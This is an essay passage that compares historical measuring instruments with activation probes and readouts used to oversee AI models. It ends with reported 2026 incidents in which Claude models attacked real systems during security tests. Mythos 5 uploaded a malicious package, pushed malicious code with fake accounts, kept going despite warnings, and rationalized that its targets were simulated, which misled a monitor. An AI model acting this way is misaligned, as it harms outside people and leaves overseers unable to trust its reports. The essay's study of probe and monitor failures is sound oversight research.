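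Farman remembered events differently. In an interview quoted below the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he says that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. McPeters and Bhartia had their own reputations to protect, so their denial alone would not settle this. But the conference summary predates the *Nature* paper by about five months, which is strong evidence that someone at NASA had looked. Schmidt concludes that the main problem was poor communication between separate groups, and the record supports him. Expectations did delay the discovery, but through a cautious limit and a faulty second opinion, not through deleted data.

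Within months of the *Nature* paper, there was little doubt that the hole existed. In August 1985, NASA's scientists presented a satellite map in Prague showing that the loss covered all of Antarctica. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had also reported low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, though few people noticed.

Scientists accepted the readings before they knew why the experts' predictions had failed. Farman and his colleagues blamed chlorine for the ozone loss, but others suggested that air with little ozone was rising from below or that the Sun's activity was responsible. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chlorine was destroying ozone through reactions on the surfaces of clouds that form in the extreme cold of polar winter. The models had left these reactions out. Research flights in 1987 provided the decisive evidence.

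People who monitor AI models also set limits on which readings they believe. They can learn from NASA to keep and count the readings they exclude, because a sudden cluster of rejected readings in one place deserves an investigation. If they consult a trusted third source when a specialist disagrees with a probe, they should check that source too, because the one at the South Pole was wrong.

### What the winning instruments had in common

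The table compares the four cases on the features that helped the instruments win.

| Instrument | Test on known targets | Independent replication | Why the experts erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Distant objects on Earth | Observers with other telescopes | They looked too briefly, through lenses that also produced false images |
| Turn indicator | A chair that everyone could see turning | Repeated tests with different pilots | The inner ear stops sensing a steady turn |
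| DNA test | Samples from known people | Other laboratories | They rarely learned that a match was false |
| Ground ozone instrument | Calibration and years of ordinary readings | The satellite and another Antarctic station | Their models left out reactions on polar clouds |

Researchers have tested activation readouts on known targets, namely secrets and beliefs planted in models. The better readouts often pass these tests, whereas Weber's gravitational-wave detectors missed even artificial pulses. But planted lies may be very different from a model's spontaneous lies, so a readout that detects the first may not detect the second. Horky made a similar objection to the telescope, arguing that its accuracy on ships did not show that it was accurate on the moons of Jupiter. The pulse oximeter's tests had the same weakness. The rotating chair was a better test because pilots rely on the same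 inner ear in the chair as they do when flying through cloud.

Activation readouts have a much weaker record of replication. Two teams' deception probes for the same Llama model gave very different results on sandbagging, and two natural language autoencoders for one model failed the test of agreement that Regnault's air thermometers passed. Replication is also harder for outsiders than it was in Galileo's time. Santini could grind his own lenses, but outsiders can read a closed model's activations only with the developer's permission. A developer that wants others to believe its readout should let an outside team build a second one.

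There is often good reason to expect an expert to err if she reads only the model's text. The lies in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment left no clue in the text, and Wen and colleagues' models had learned to make wrong answers convincing. Like the chair, these experiments establish the weakness without relying on the disputed readout. They show that the reader's judgment is less reliable than it feels to her, but they don't show that she is wrong about a particular transcript.

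There is no such general reason to doubt a radiologist who calls a growth benign. She can see the scan, and she may know about the patient's pneumonia. An overseer who wants to side with the readout needs either a specific explanation for her mistake, such as a type of growth that radiologists are known to miss, or enough confirmed cases to make an explanation unnecessary, as the ozone researchers had.

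## Instruments that were wrong or trusted too far

People who resist a new instrument are sometimes right, though the telescope and the turn indicator can make such resistance look foolish. The four instruments described here all gave precise readings, and each misled people for a different reason.

### Satellite temperatures

Since late 1978, American weather satellites have measured the microwaves that oxygen in the atmosphere gives off, which become stronger as the air warms. Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) turned the measurements into a temperature record that covered almost the whole planet. The Bangor Daily News reported in 1990 that they had found large swings from year to year but no long-term warming or cooling in the first decade. By 1995, their record for the lowest few kilometres of air showed cooling of 0.05°C per decade,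 while surface thermometers showed warming of 0.13°C per decade.

The surface and the air above it need not warm at the same rate, but the gap was hard to explain. When moist air rises in the tropics, its vapour condenses and releases heat, so the air above should warm more than the surface. In the 2006 US government report *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere*, Wigley, Ramaswamy and colleagues note that people had used the gap to challenge both climate models and the reality of human-induced warming.

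The satellites do not measure the lowest layer of air directly. Spencer and Christy estimated its temperature from two sets of views, one looking nearly straight down (N) and one looking out towards the horizon (L). The slanted views pick up more of their signal from higher air, so subtracting them leaves an estimate for the air below:

lower-air temperature = 4N − 3L.

The large multipliers also magnify small errors. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the Californian company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), found that nobody had allowed for friction with the thin upper atmosphere, which was making the satellites sink by about 1.2 kilometres a year. This slightly changed the angles at which they viewed the air, adding a false warming of 0.008°C per decade to N and 0.052°C to L. The formula turned these into a false cooling of 0.12°C per decade (4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 = −0.12). Removing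 this error changed the trend from a cooling of 0.05°C per decade to a warming of 0.07°C.

Christy accepted that the effect was real. But according to Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate*, he said three other factors compensated for it and left a cooling of 0.01°C per decade. One of his new adjustments contained another mistake.

That adjustment concerned the time of day. Each satellite should pass over a given place at the same local time, but its orbit slowly drifts. If its pass drifts from early afternoon towards evening, it will record a cooling even if the climate hasn't changed. To correct for this, Christy and Spencer had to know how quickly the air warms or cools at that hour. They estimated this by comparing measurements from the left and right of the satellite's path, where local times differ slightly.

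Mears and Wentz, in *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements*, explain what went wrong with a simple case. Suppose all the air is warming by 1°C per hour. On the side where local time is earlier, the air should be about a third of a degree cooler than directly below the satellite. But the inner views on that side are about 14 minutes behind and the outer ones about 30, so N is 0.23°C cooler and L is 0.51°C cooler. The formula gives

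4 × (−0.23) − 3 × (−0.51) = +0.61.

The estimate has the wrong sign and is nearly twice as large as it should be. If only the surface warms during the day, the sign is right but the estimate is about a third of the true value. Most places on Earth fall between these two cases.

Mears and Wentz became suspicious partly because Christy and Spencer's corrections for the lower air in the tropics and for a deeper layer had opposite signs. This made little physical sense, since much of the daily cycle originates near the ground. Mears and Wentz could make the comparison because Christy and Spencer had shared the numerical values of the correction with them. Mears and Wentz then made their own correction, using the daily cycle in a climate model. The table shows the trends from 1979 to 2003 in degrees per decade.

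| Region | UAH before the fix | UAH after the fix | Mears and Wentz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole globe | 0.087 | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Tropics | −0.015 | 0.051 | 0.153 |

Christy and Spencer acknowledged the mistake in 2005 but argued that the new global trend was still within the old one's error margin of 0.05°C. RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005), by climate scientists critical of the pair, replied that this margin allowed for uncertainty in how to build the record, but not for actual errors. An overseer should read a probe's published error margin the same way, because it can cover only the faults its builders thought of.

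*Radiosonde Daytime Biases and Late-20th Century Warming* (Sherwood, Lanzante and colleagues, 2005) found a bias in the daytime readings of the weather balloons that had seemed to confirm the satellite record. Sunlight heats a balloon's thermometer, and as manufacturers reduced this effect, the readings fell and hid some of the real warming. When Christy and Spencer said that American balloon data supported their corrected satellite record, Sherwood and Lanzante pointed out that Christy and Spencer had said the same of the old one. As RealClimate notes, a comparison that both versions pass may be a poor test of the trend.

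The surface thermometers had correctly shown that the planet was warming, and by 2006 every current satellite and balloon record showed it too. In their report, Wigley and colleagues, who included both Christy and Mears, concluded that the significant global discrepancy no longer existed, although differences in the tropics remained unexplained. They also warned that the adjustments rely on expert judgment, that no traceable standard exists to check them against, and that teams starting from the same raw data get quite different trends.

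Satellite temperature records still disagree. For 1979 to 2024, *State of the Climate in 2024* (2025) gives a global trend of 0.15°C per decade for the UAH record, 0.23°C for RSS and 0.15°C for a record from the US weather agency NOAA that begins in 1981. The median of nine records, including balloons and reconstructions that combine many kinds of data, is 0.20°C. One reason for the spread is that two satellites in orbit together, NOAA-14 and NOAA-15, measured different rates of warming. Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues (2023), in *Tropospheric Temperature*, report that when NOAA's scientists began calibrating the older instruments against the newer ones, a trend for a deeper layer of air fell from 0.23°C to 0.14°C per decade.

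Christy and Spencer's doubts about climate models were also partly justified. Po-Chedley and colleagues, who include scientists from the competing teams, say that the models tend to simulate faster warming in the lower atmosphere than satellites have observed, especially in the tropics. They attribute this partly to faults in the models and partly to natural variation, and think errors in the satellite records may also contribute.

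The satellite errors came mainly from the calculations that turned the raw signal into the published number, rather than from the sensors. It took a second team with access to the intermediate values to find the mistakes. If a developer publishes a probe's score without the activations, the choice of layer and the averaging method, it is almost impossible for outsiders to find this kind of mistake.

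### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos travelled about 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, which would make them about one part in 40,000 faster than light.

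The team had spent months looking for a mistake. They had detected about 16,000 neutrinos, measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, and put the total uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, which made the result six standard deviations from zero. If the team had estimated its errors correctly, chance would produce a gap that large about twice in a billion tries.

Few physicists believed it. Einstein's theory of relativity, which rules out such speeds, had passed a century of precise tests. In 1987 astronomers had also seen a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and its neutrinos reached Earth only a few hours before its light, as expected from the way such stars collapse. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos had much less energy than CERN's, so the comparison was not conclusive. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow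 then calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light would lose most of their energy on the way to Gran Sasso, but the neutrinos detected there had not lost that energy.

The team repeated the measurement that autumn to answer one of the main objections. CERN had been sending its particles in pulses about 10 microseconds long, so nobody knew when any particular neutrino had set out, and the team had to infer the travel time statistically. This time CERN sent pulses three nanoseconds long, and twenty neutrinos from them arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the pulses, but the team had used the same clock as before.

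The underground laboratory's clock was behind, so it recorded too early a time for every neutrino. Its time signal came from a GPS receiver on the surface through an optical fibre more than eight kilometres long, and someone had not fully screwed in the fibre's connector. Less light got through, so the circuit at the end took about 73 nanoseconds longer to register each signal. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, had hidden about 15 nanoseconds of the error.

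The team found the loose connector in December 2011 and announced both faults the following February. To learn how long it had been loose, they compared the times that OPERA and a neighbouring detector recorded for cosmic-ray particles that crossed both. The two detectors' clocks had disagreed by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011. In March 2012, ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, reported that its neutrinos had arrived when light would have. In OPERA's corrected results, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, well within the margin of error.

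### When a strong prior justifies disbelief

The physicists rejected a very precise reading because they were sure it could not be right. Bayes' rule supports their decision, even though it sounds dogmatic.

Suppose a physicist gave faster-than-light neutrinos a one-in-a-million chance before the announcement. If the chance of a false result were two in a billion, the likelihood ratio would be 500 million, and the physicist's probability would rise to 99.8%. But the two-in-a-billion figure is right only if the team had found every fault. If there were a 1% chance that a complicated new experiment contained an unnoticed fault of this size, the likelihood ratio would be only about 100, and the probability would rise to one in 10,000. Collecting more neutrinos would hardly change this, because the measurements would all depend on the same clock.

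By the same calculation, a second experiment that got the same result with its own clock and distance measurement should have raised the physicist's probability for the claim to about 1%, and a third to about 50%. Many physicists said in 2011 that they were waiting for this kind of replication. No evidence could have persuaded someone who gave the claim a probability of zero.

A strong prior also has to come from tests under conditions like those in dispute. Relativity had passed such tests with fast particles in accelerators. The models that predicted only a slight loss of ozone rested on good chemistry, but nobody had tested them in the extreme cold of an Antarctic winter. Confidence in them was therefore a much weaker reason to doubt a low reading. The pilots in cloud had no good reason to doubt their instruments, because their confidence came from flights in clear weather.

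Experts on AI models rarely have grounds for disbelief as strong as the physicists had. A specialist who judges a transcript honest may start from a 5% chance of deception, as in the earlier calculations, but nothing she knows about language models would justify one in a million. If she rejects a probe's flag as impossible, the overseer can ask what result would change her mind. Her disbelief should count for less if she can't name one.

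The physicist's doubt is a better guide when a readout implies something extraordinary. Suppose a natural language autoencoder's description suggests that a small, old model has been planning an elaborate fraud for weeks, although the model keeps no memory between conversations. A fault in the readout is much more likely than the fraud, and the overseer should look for that fault before generating more descriptions with the same autoencoder.

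### Electronic fetal monitoring

A fetal heart monitor can be accurate and still lead doctors to the wrong decision. During labour, a baby who gets too little oxygen may suffer brain damage or die, and its heart rate often changes first. Midwives and doctors used to listen to the heartbeat at intervals. In the late 1960s, manufacturers began selling electronic monitors that record it continuously. Many doctors attributed cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, largely to lack of oxygen at birth, and they expected the monitors to prevent most cases.

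Hospitals adopted electronic fetal monitors before anyone had run a randomized trial of them. The first trial, which Albert Haverkamp and colleagues published in 1976, assigned 483 women with high-risk pregnancies in Denver to a monitor or to a nurse who regularly listened to the baby's heartbeat. The babies did equally well, but about 17% of the monitored women had a caesarean section, compared with about 7% of the others. Even so, American hospitals were electronically monitoring nearly half of all births by 1980 and about 85% by 2002.

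In 2017 Zarko Alfirevic and colleagues pooled 13 trials, with more than 37,000 women in total, for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. The table shows the risk with continuous monitoring divided by the risk with regular listening, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
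| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |
| Death of the baby | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |

Monitoring halved the risk of seizures, but seizures are rare. In the largest trial, in Dublin, 12 babies in the monitored group had seizures, compared with 27 in the other group, out of about 13,000 births. The benefit did not seem to last. At age four, 12 children from the monitored group and 10 from the other had cerebral palsy. Deaths were too uncommon for the trials to rule out a modest increase or decrease. The clearest result was a 63% increase in caesareans, which are major operations and carry risks.

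The monitors measured heart rate correctly, apart from occasional cases where they picked up the mother's pulse instead. But heart rate was a weak guide to danger. Karin Nelson and colleagues studied this in 1996 using births in California. Among full-sized babies who later had cerebral palsy, 27% had shown one of the two most worrying heart rate patterns during labour, but so had about 9% of healthy babies, so the likelihood ratio was about 3. Since fewer than one in a thousand of the monitored babies developed cerebral palsy, 99.8% of those with one of these patterns did not.

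Most cerebral palsy does not begin during labour, which limited how much better reading of the traces could have helped. Later research attributed only about a tenth of cases to lack of oxygen during birth. Doctors also read the traces inconsistently. In a Danish study of 1987, four obstetricians examined the same 50 traces and all agreed on just 22%. Two months later, they judged 21% of the traces differently.

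The people who kept listening at intervals and asked for trials had been right. But hospitals found it hard to give up the monitors, because one nurse could watch several women's traces at once and doctors feared that a court would blame them if a baby was harmed and no trace existed.

An activation readout could fail in the same way. Suppose a probe correctly detects that an agent represents a way to cheat on its task. Most agents that notice an opportunity to cheat may not take it, so an overseer who halts every flagged run could stop a lot of useful work and prevent little harm. Accuracy tests on labelled examples would not reveal this problem. To check for it, the overseer could randomly assign runs to the usual checks alone or to the usual checks plus the probe, then compare confirmed misconduct and needless halts between the two groups. It is best to run this trial before staff, regulators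 or courts come to expect a probe score for every run.

### The polygraph

The polygraph is the closest precedent for a deception probe because people have relied on it to detect lies for about a century. It records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and pulse while an examiner asks questions. In the most common test for criminal investigations, the examiner compares reactions to relevant questions, such as "Did you take the money?", with reactions to comparison questions, such as "Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you?" In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and an innocent person to the comparison questions.

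The polygraph measures arousal, which can come from lying, fear, anger or surprise at the question. No known bodily reaction occurs only when someone lies, so an innocent person who is afraid of being disbelieved may also react more strongly to the question about the money.

The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) at the request of the Department of Energy, which was using them to screen staff with access to nuclear secrets. The committee found 57 studies that met its minimum standards. The median AUROC was 0.86 in laboratory experiments and 0.89 in the few studies of real investigations. The committee concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies about a specific incident from the truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested have no training in how to beat the test.

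Even these figures are probably too high. In most of the laboratory experiments, volunteers committed a pretend theft and had little to lose if they failed. Studies of real cases often relied on confessions to establish who was guilty, and examiners press for confessions mostly after someone fails the test. Guilty people who passed were unlikely to confess, so the data tended to leave out those mistakes. Hair examiners had the same difficulty learning about their mistakes.

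Screening is much harder than investigating a known crime because almost everyone tested is innocent. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an AUROC of 0.90. The table shows the committee's results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

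An employee who fails at the first threshold has a 0.5% chance of being a spy. At the second threshold, the chance is about 5%, but most of the spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, and warned that overconfidence in the test could itself endanger security. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

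People can also learn to beat the test. In experiments that Charles Honts and colleagues published in 1994, guilty volunteers received up to half an hour of coaching. Some learned to bite their tongues or press their toes against the floor during the comparison questions, and others to count backwards by sevens. About half of the coached volunteers passed.

### How far the comparison with probes holds

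Developers test most deception probes on staged lies, which have the same weakness as the volunteers' pretend thefts. A probe may also respond to something that often accompanies deception but can have innocent causes. A model that is accused of lying, plays a villain in a story or discusses fraud with an accountant might have some of the same activations as one that is lying. Any test of a probe's false positive rate should include these cases, which are the equivalent of the frightened innocent person.

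The published accuracy figures favour probes over the polygraph. At the rates Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, a probe would catch nearly all the spies and wrongly accuse about 100 people, compared with the polygraph's 1,598. But they measured the probe's false positive rate on ordinary chat, whereas the innocent people who take a polygraph are under suspicion.

The strongest reason to expect more from probes than from polygraphs is that probes measure part of the computation that produces the answer, while the sweat a polygraph measures has no role in producing a lie. Researchers can also steer a model, rerun it with one detail altered or train it to have a known secret, which a polygraph examiner can't do with a suspect. But a signal from inside the computation doesn't necessarily indicate deception. It may not even have much effect on behaviour, as the steering test of the evaluation-awareness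 probe suggested.

In other ways, the polygraph has the advantage over the probe. Human bodies have changed little in a century, so examiners can learn from old cases, while developers replace their models every few months and have to validate each probe again. Polygraphs also produce confessions from people who believe the machine works, and a confession may lead to evidence that anyone can check, whereas a probe gives an investigator only a score. Finally, a suspect has to learn countermeasures deliberately, but a developer who penalizes a model for setting off a probe could accidentally teach it to avoid detection.

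The National Research Council's distinction between using a polygraph to investigate a specific incident and using it for screening also applies to probes. If an investigator already has reason to suspect a model of a particular lie, a probe with an AUROC of 0.86 can provide useful evidence. When the same probe scans thousands of transcripts, its flag on any one of them can't by itself justify action.

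### Four different faults

The satellite record was wrong because of errors in data processing, and OPERA's result was wrong because of faulty hardware. With fetal monitoring, the readings were correct but people drew the wrong conclusions from them. The polygraph's problem was what it measured. For each of these faults, the table gives a similar one that an activation readout might have and a check that could reveal it.

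| Fault | Possible counterpart in a readout | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing (satellites) | Averaging over tokens hides a short lie | Another team starts again from the stored activations |
| Hardware (OPERA) | A software fault saves activations from the wrong layer | A second system that shares no code reads the same model |
| Inference (fetal monitor) | The model represents a way to cheat but would not use it | A randomized trial of acting on the readout |
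| Thing measured (polygraph) | The probe responds to accusations, not lies | Honest replies to hostile questions |

Accuracy tests on labelled examples can miss all four. For example, they would miss the hardware fault if it affected the training and test data equally, because the probe would then work well on whichever layer the software had saved.

Some faults are much easier to repair than others. Christy and Spencer corrected a formula, OPERA's physicists tightened a connector, and both groups could then use the measurements they already had. A more precise heart monitor would not have prevented cerebral palsy that began before labour, and a more sensitive polygraph would detect an innocent person's fear more reliably. If a probe has a fault like the monitor's or the polygraph's, more training data of the same kind will not help, and the overseer needs to use the reading differently or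 measure something else.

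## Disputes on record over AI models

Few disputes between activation readouts and human judgment of AI models are on record, and none has been settled as clearly as the case of the loose connector at Gran Sasso. In the most fully documented dispute, a company's analysts judged several of its models from what the models wrote, then changed their minds within six weeks, partly because of readings from inside one model.

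### Why Claude models attacked real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during capture-the-flag tests, security exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data by hacking into a practice network. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's analysts read the models' written reasoning, in which the models regularly called the internet a simulation. The analysts said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also described one model as believing it was in a simulation.

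Anthropic revised this account in two steps. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the incidents partly on "motivated reasoning". On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew the strong form of the July claim, saying it had been wrong to infer so confidently what Claude believed from Claude's statements alone. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

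In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. When the site's bot defences suggested that this was the real PyPI, Mythos 5 wrote that attacking the real PyPI would not be okay, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

The July explanation was that Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated and attacked because of this belief. Activation readouts are relevant mainly to whether it held the belief. Whether the belief caused the attacks can be tested without readouts.

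### What the readouts of Mythos 5 showed

One of the two readouts Anthropic used, the template lens (T-lens), measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. In sentences that called the environment simulated, T-lens scores for words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model had written no such words there.

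That difference is small. If the control shows the normal background, about 70% of the elevated positions (8.2 out of 11.6) would have been elevated anyway. The T-lens also can't show what the uncertainty was about. It could be about whether the next command will work rather than whether the surroundings are simulated.

The second readout was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences but often gets details wrong. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA's description indicated that something was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real Stripe checkout page. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't question the simulation, so the NLA could not have copied the idea from nearby words.

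Anthropic gave a control figure for the T-lens but not for this count, which makes the count hard to interpret. If the NLA calls things real on 15% of actions even when a model has no doubts, about 35 of the 44 signals would be background. If the rate is 2%, about five would be. "Real" can also mean that a page loaded properly instead of returning an error. Researchers could measure the background rate by running the same NLA on Mythos 5 in a simulated exercise that the model correctly describes as simulated.

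Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. The NLA's descriptions showed signs of rationalization in 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. An answer counted if at least ten tokens showed such signs in at least three of five NLA runs. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing".

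Anthropic pointed out a benign reading of this result. In these answers, the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it probably would have carried on afterwards. The NLA may simply have described the text, which was building a justification whether or not the model believed it.

A second model in the investigation, an internal research model that had also attacked outside systems, provided a rough comparison. When it was asked what it would do if its target were certainly real, 225 of its 300 answers stated that it would stop. In 210 of those 225, it carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. NLA readouts showed stable signs of rationalization in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

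This doesn't rule out the benign reading, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing that the NLA could describe. There may also have been very few such answers, perhaps only the 15 left over from the 225, in which case a 5% rate would produce no signals about half the time. A more informative test would have the model argue that an environment is simulated when it plainly is. If the NLA still described rationalization in about 4% of answers, the benign reading would be right.

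Anthropic said the readout evidence on Mythos 5 was inconclusive on its own but weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That assessment seems about right for the hedging words, but it may give too much weight to the evidence from the 103 answers.

### Tests that changed what the model saw

The stronger evidence against the July account came from experiments that did not use activations. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%.

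Differences in setup explain part of that gap. The original had been told that there was no internet access, while the copies had not, and the copies were answering a direct question while the original was working on a task. But the original did more than overlook the evidence, because it described 72% of the outputs as belonging to the simulation and never tested that idea systematically.

Anthropic also paused the incident at many points to see how the model's answers changed. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world impact in about 88% of answers. By action 250 of 1,881, that figure had dropped to about 15%, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

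The most important experiments used resampling, in which the researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in the saved transcript, edited its most recent input, and compared what it did next.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Cues that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload | Statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share of runs with actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45% |
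| A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | No run uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, placed last in the context | 90% of runs stopped immediately |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% of runs stopped |

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. The cues in the first row changed what the model wrote but not what it did. The second row partly supports the July account, because the model gave up the original plan when the evidence left no room for interpretation. It seems to have needed some possibility, however slight, that the target was simulated, and to have found one whenever the evidence allowed. The analysts were right that the idea of a simulation mattered,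 but wrong to treat that idea as an honest mistake.

These experiments also have a weakness, because they restart a model in the middle of a transcript and some of its behaviour may simply continue what it had already been doing. The last two rows suggest that this effect is strong, since three turns of the model's own activity were enough to override a clear instruction in many runs.

The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth did not all turn out the same way.

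| Model | What its reasoning claimed | What made it stop or hold back in replays | What the readouts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | An unambiguous statement that the target was real | Weak signs of unstated doubt |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | A sentence in its reasoning that the target was real | Rationalization at one point, otherwise no sign of hidden knowledge |
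| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Signs that it had no permission | None reported |

For Opus 4.7, the written reasoning was a good guide. The model wrote that it knew the company was real, and adding a record of the company's long history barely changed the share of runs that engaged the target, from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access cut that share to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. One would expect these results if the model did think it had permission, although it was reckless not to check.

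### Is familiarity a reason to trust written reasoning?

Even after this investigation, Anthropic said it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability, which are sensitive to the details of their setup and leave more room for interpretation.

Experienced researchers are less likely to misunderstand a text, but the text can still be false. The July analysts understood what Mythos 5 had repeatedly written, that the internet was simulated, but they mistook this for a report of what it believed and why it acted. More practice at reading such text would not have helped unless someone had told them when they were wrong, which is the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expert intuition.

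Anthropic's results also give reasons to distrust both the model's reasoning and its follow-up answers. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In follow-up answers, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

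Written reasoning and follow-up answers also come from the same model, so agreement between them adds little evidence. A model that rationalizes while it works may well give the same rationalization when asked.

Overseers still have good reason to read the text first. It showed the analysts what Mythos 5 was planning and which moments were worth replaying, and nobody could have designed the resampling experiments without it. An NLA that often produces false claims about the text in a model's context is a poor replacement. But on whether a stated belief explains an action, I would give the most weight to experiments that change the evidence and count what the model does. Anthropic comes close to this position when it says it has the most confidence in results that compare conditions. The readouts deserve less weight than the text or the experiments, at least until someone measures how often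 they indicate doubt in a model that has none.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its own account. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can read it themselves, but they can't repeat the NLA analysis without access to the model's activations. Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate independently.

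### A second incident, judged without activations

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst, it submitted malicious code to the software project of a real, uninvolved developer, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never approved it. Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on 23 October.

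A long-running agent writes itself a summary when its context fills up. In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from one of these summaries after adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer was a real person with no link to the exercise. They then either let it continue with simulated tools or asked it about the developer.

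With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, as in the first incident. In three of the six models that showed a gap between answers and behaviour, the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked whether the developer was real instead of whether a real person would be harmed.

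The researchers also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers found no bad arguments for thinking the developer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task.

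A model could make the same one-sided errors out of habit, though, even with nothing to gain from them. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that a situation is simulated whenever they are unsure. The change over time is better evidence of a motive. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the developer simulated as it continued with the task, without new evidence. In the PyPI incident, it acknowledged less harm once it had committed to the upload. A fixed habit would not predict either change, although a model that keeps rereading its own claims might also grow more convinced of them.

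AISI's researchers assessed Mythos 5 from its behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, without using activations. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify what a model says about itself. Still, they reached much the same verdict as Anthropic had in September, which makes it more likely that Anthropic would have reached the same verdict without the NLA. But the two groups were not fully independent, because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings.

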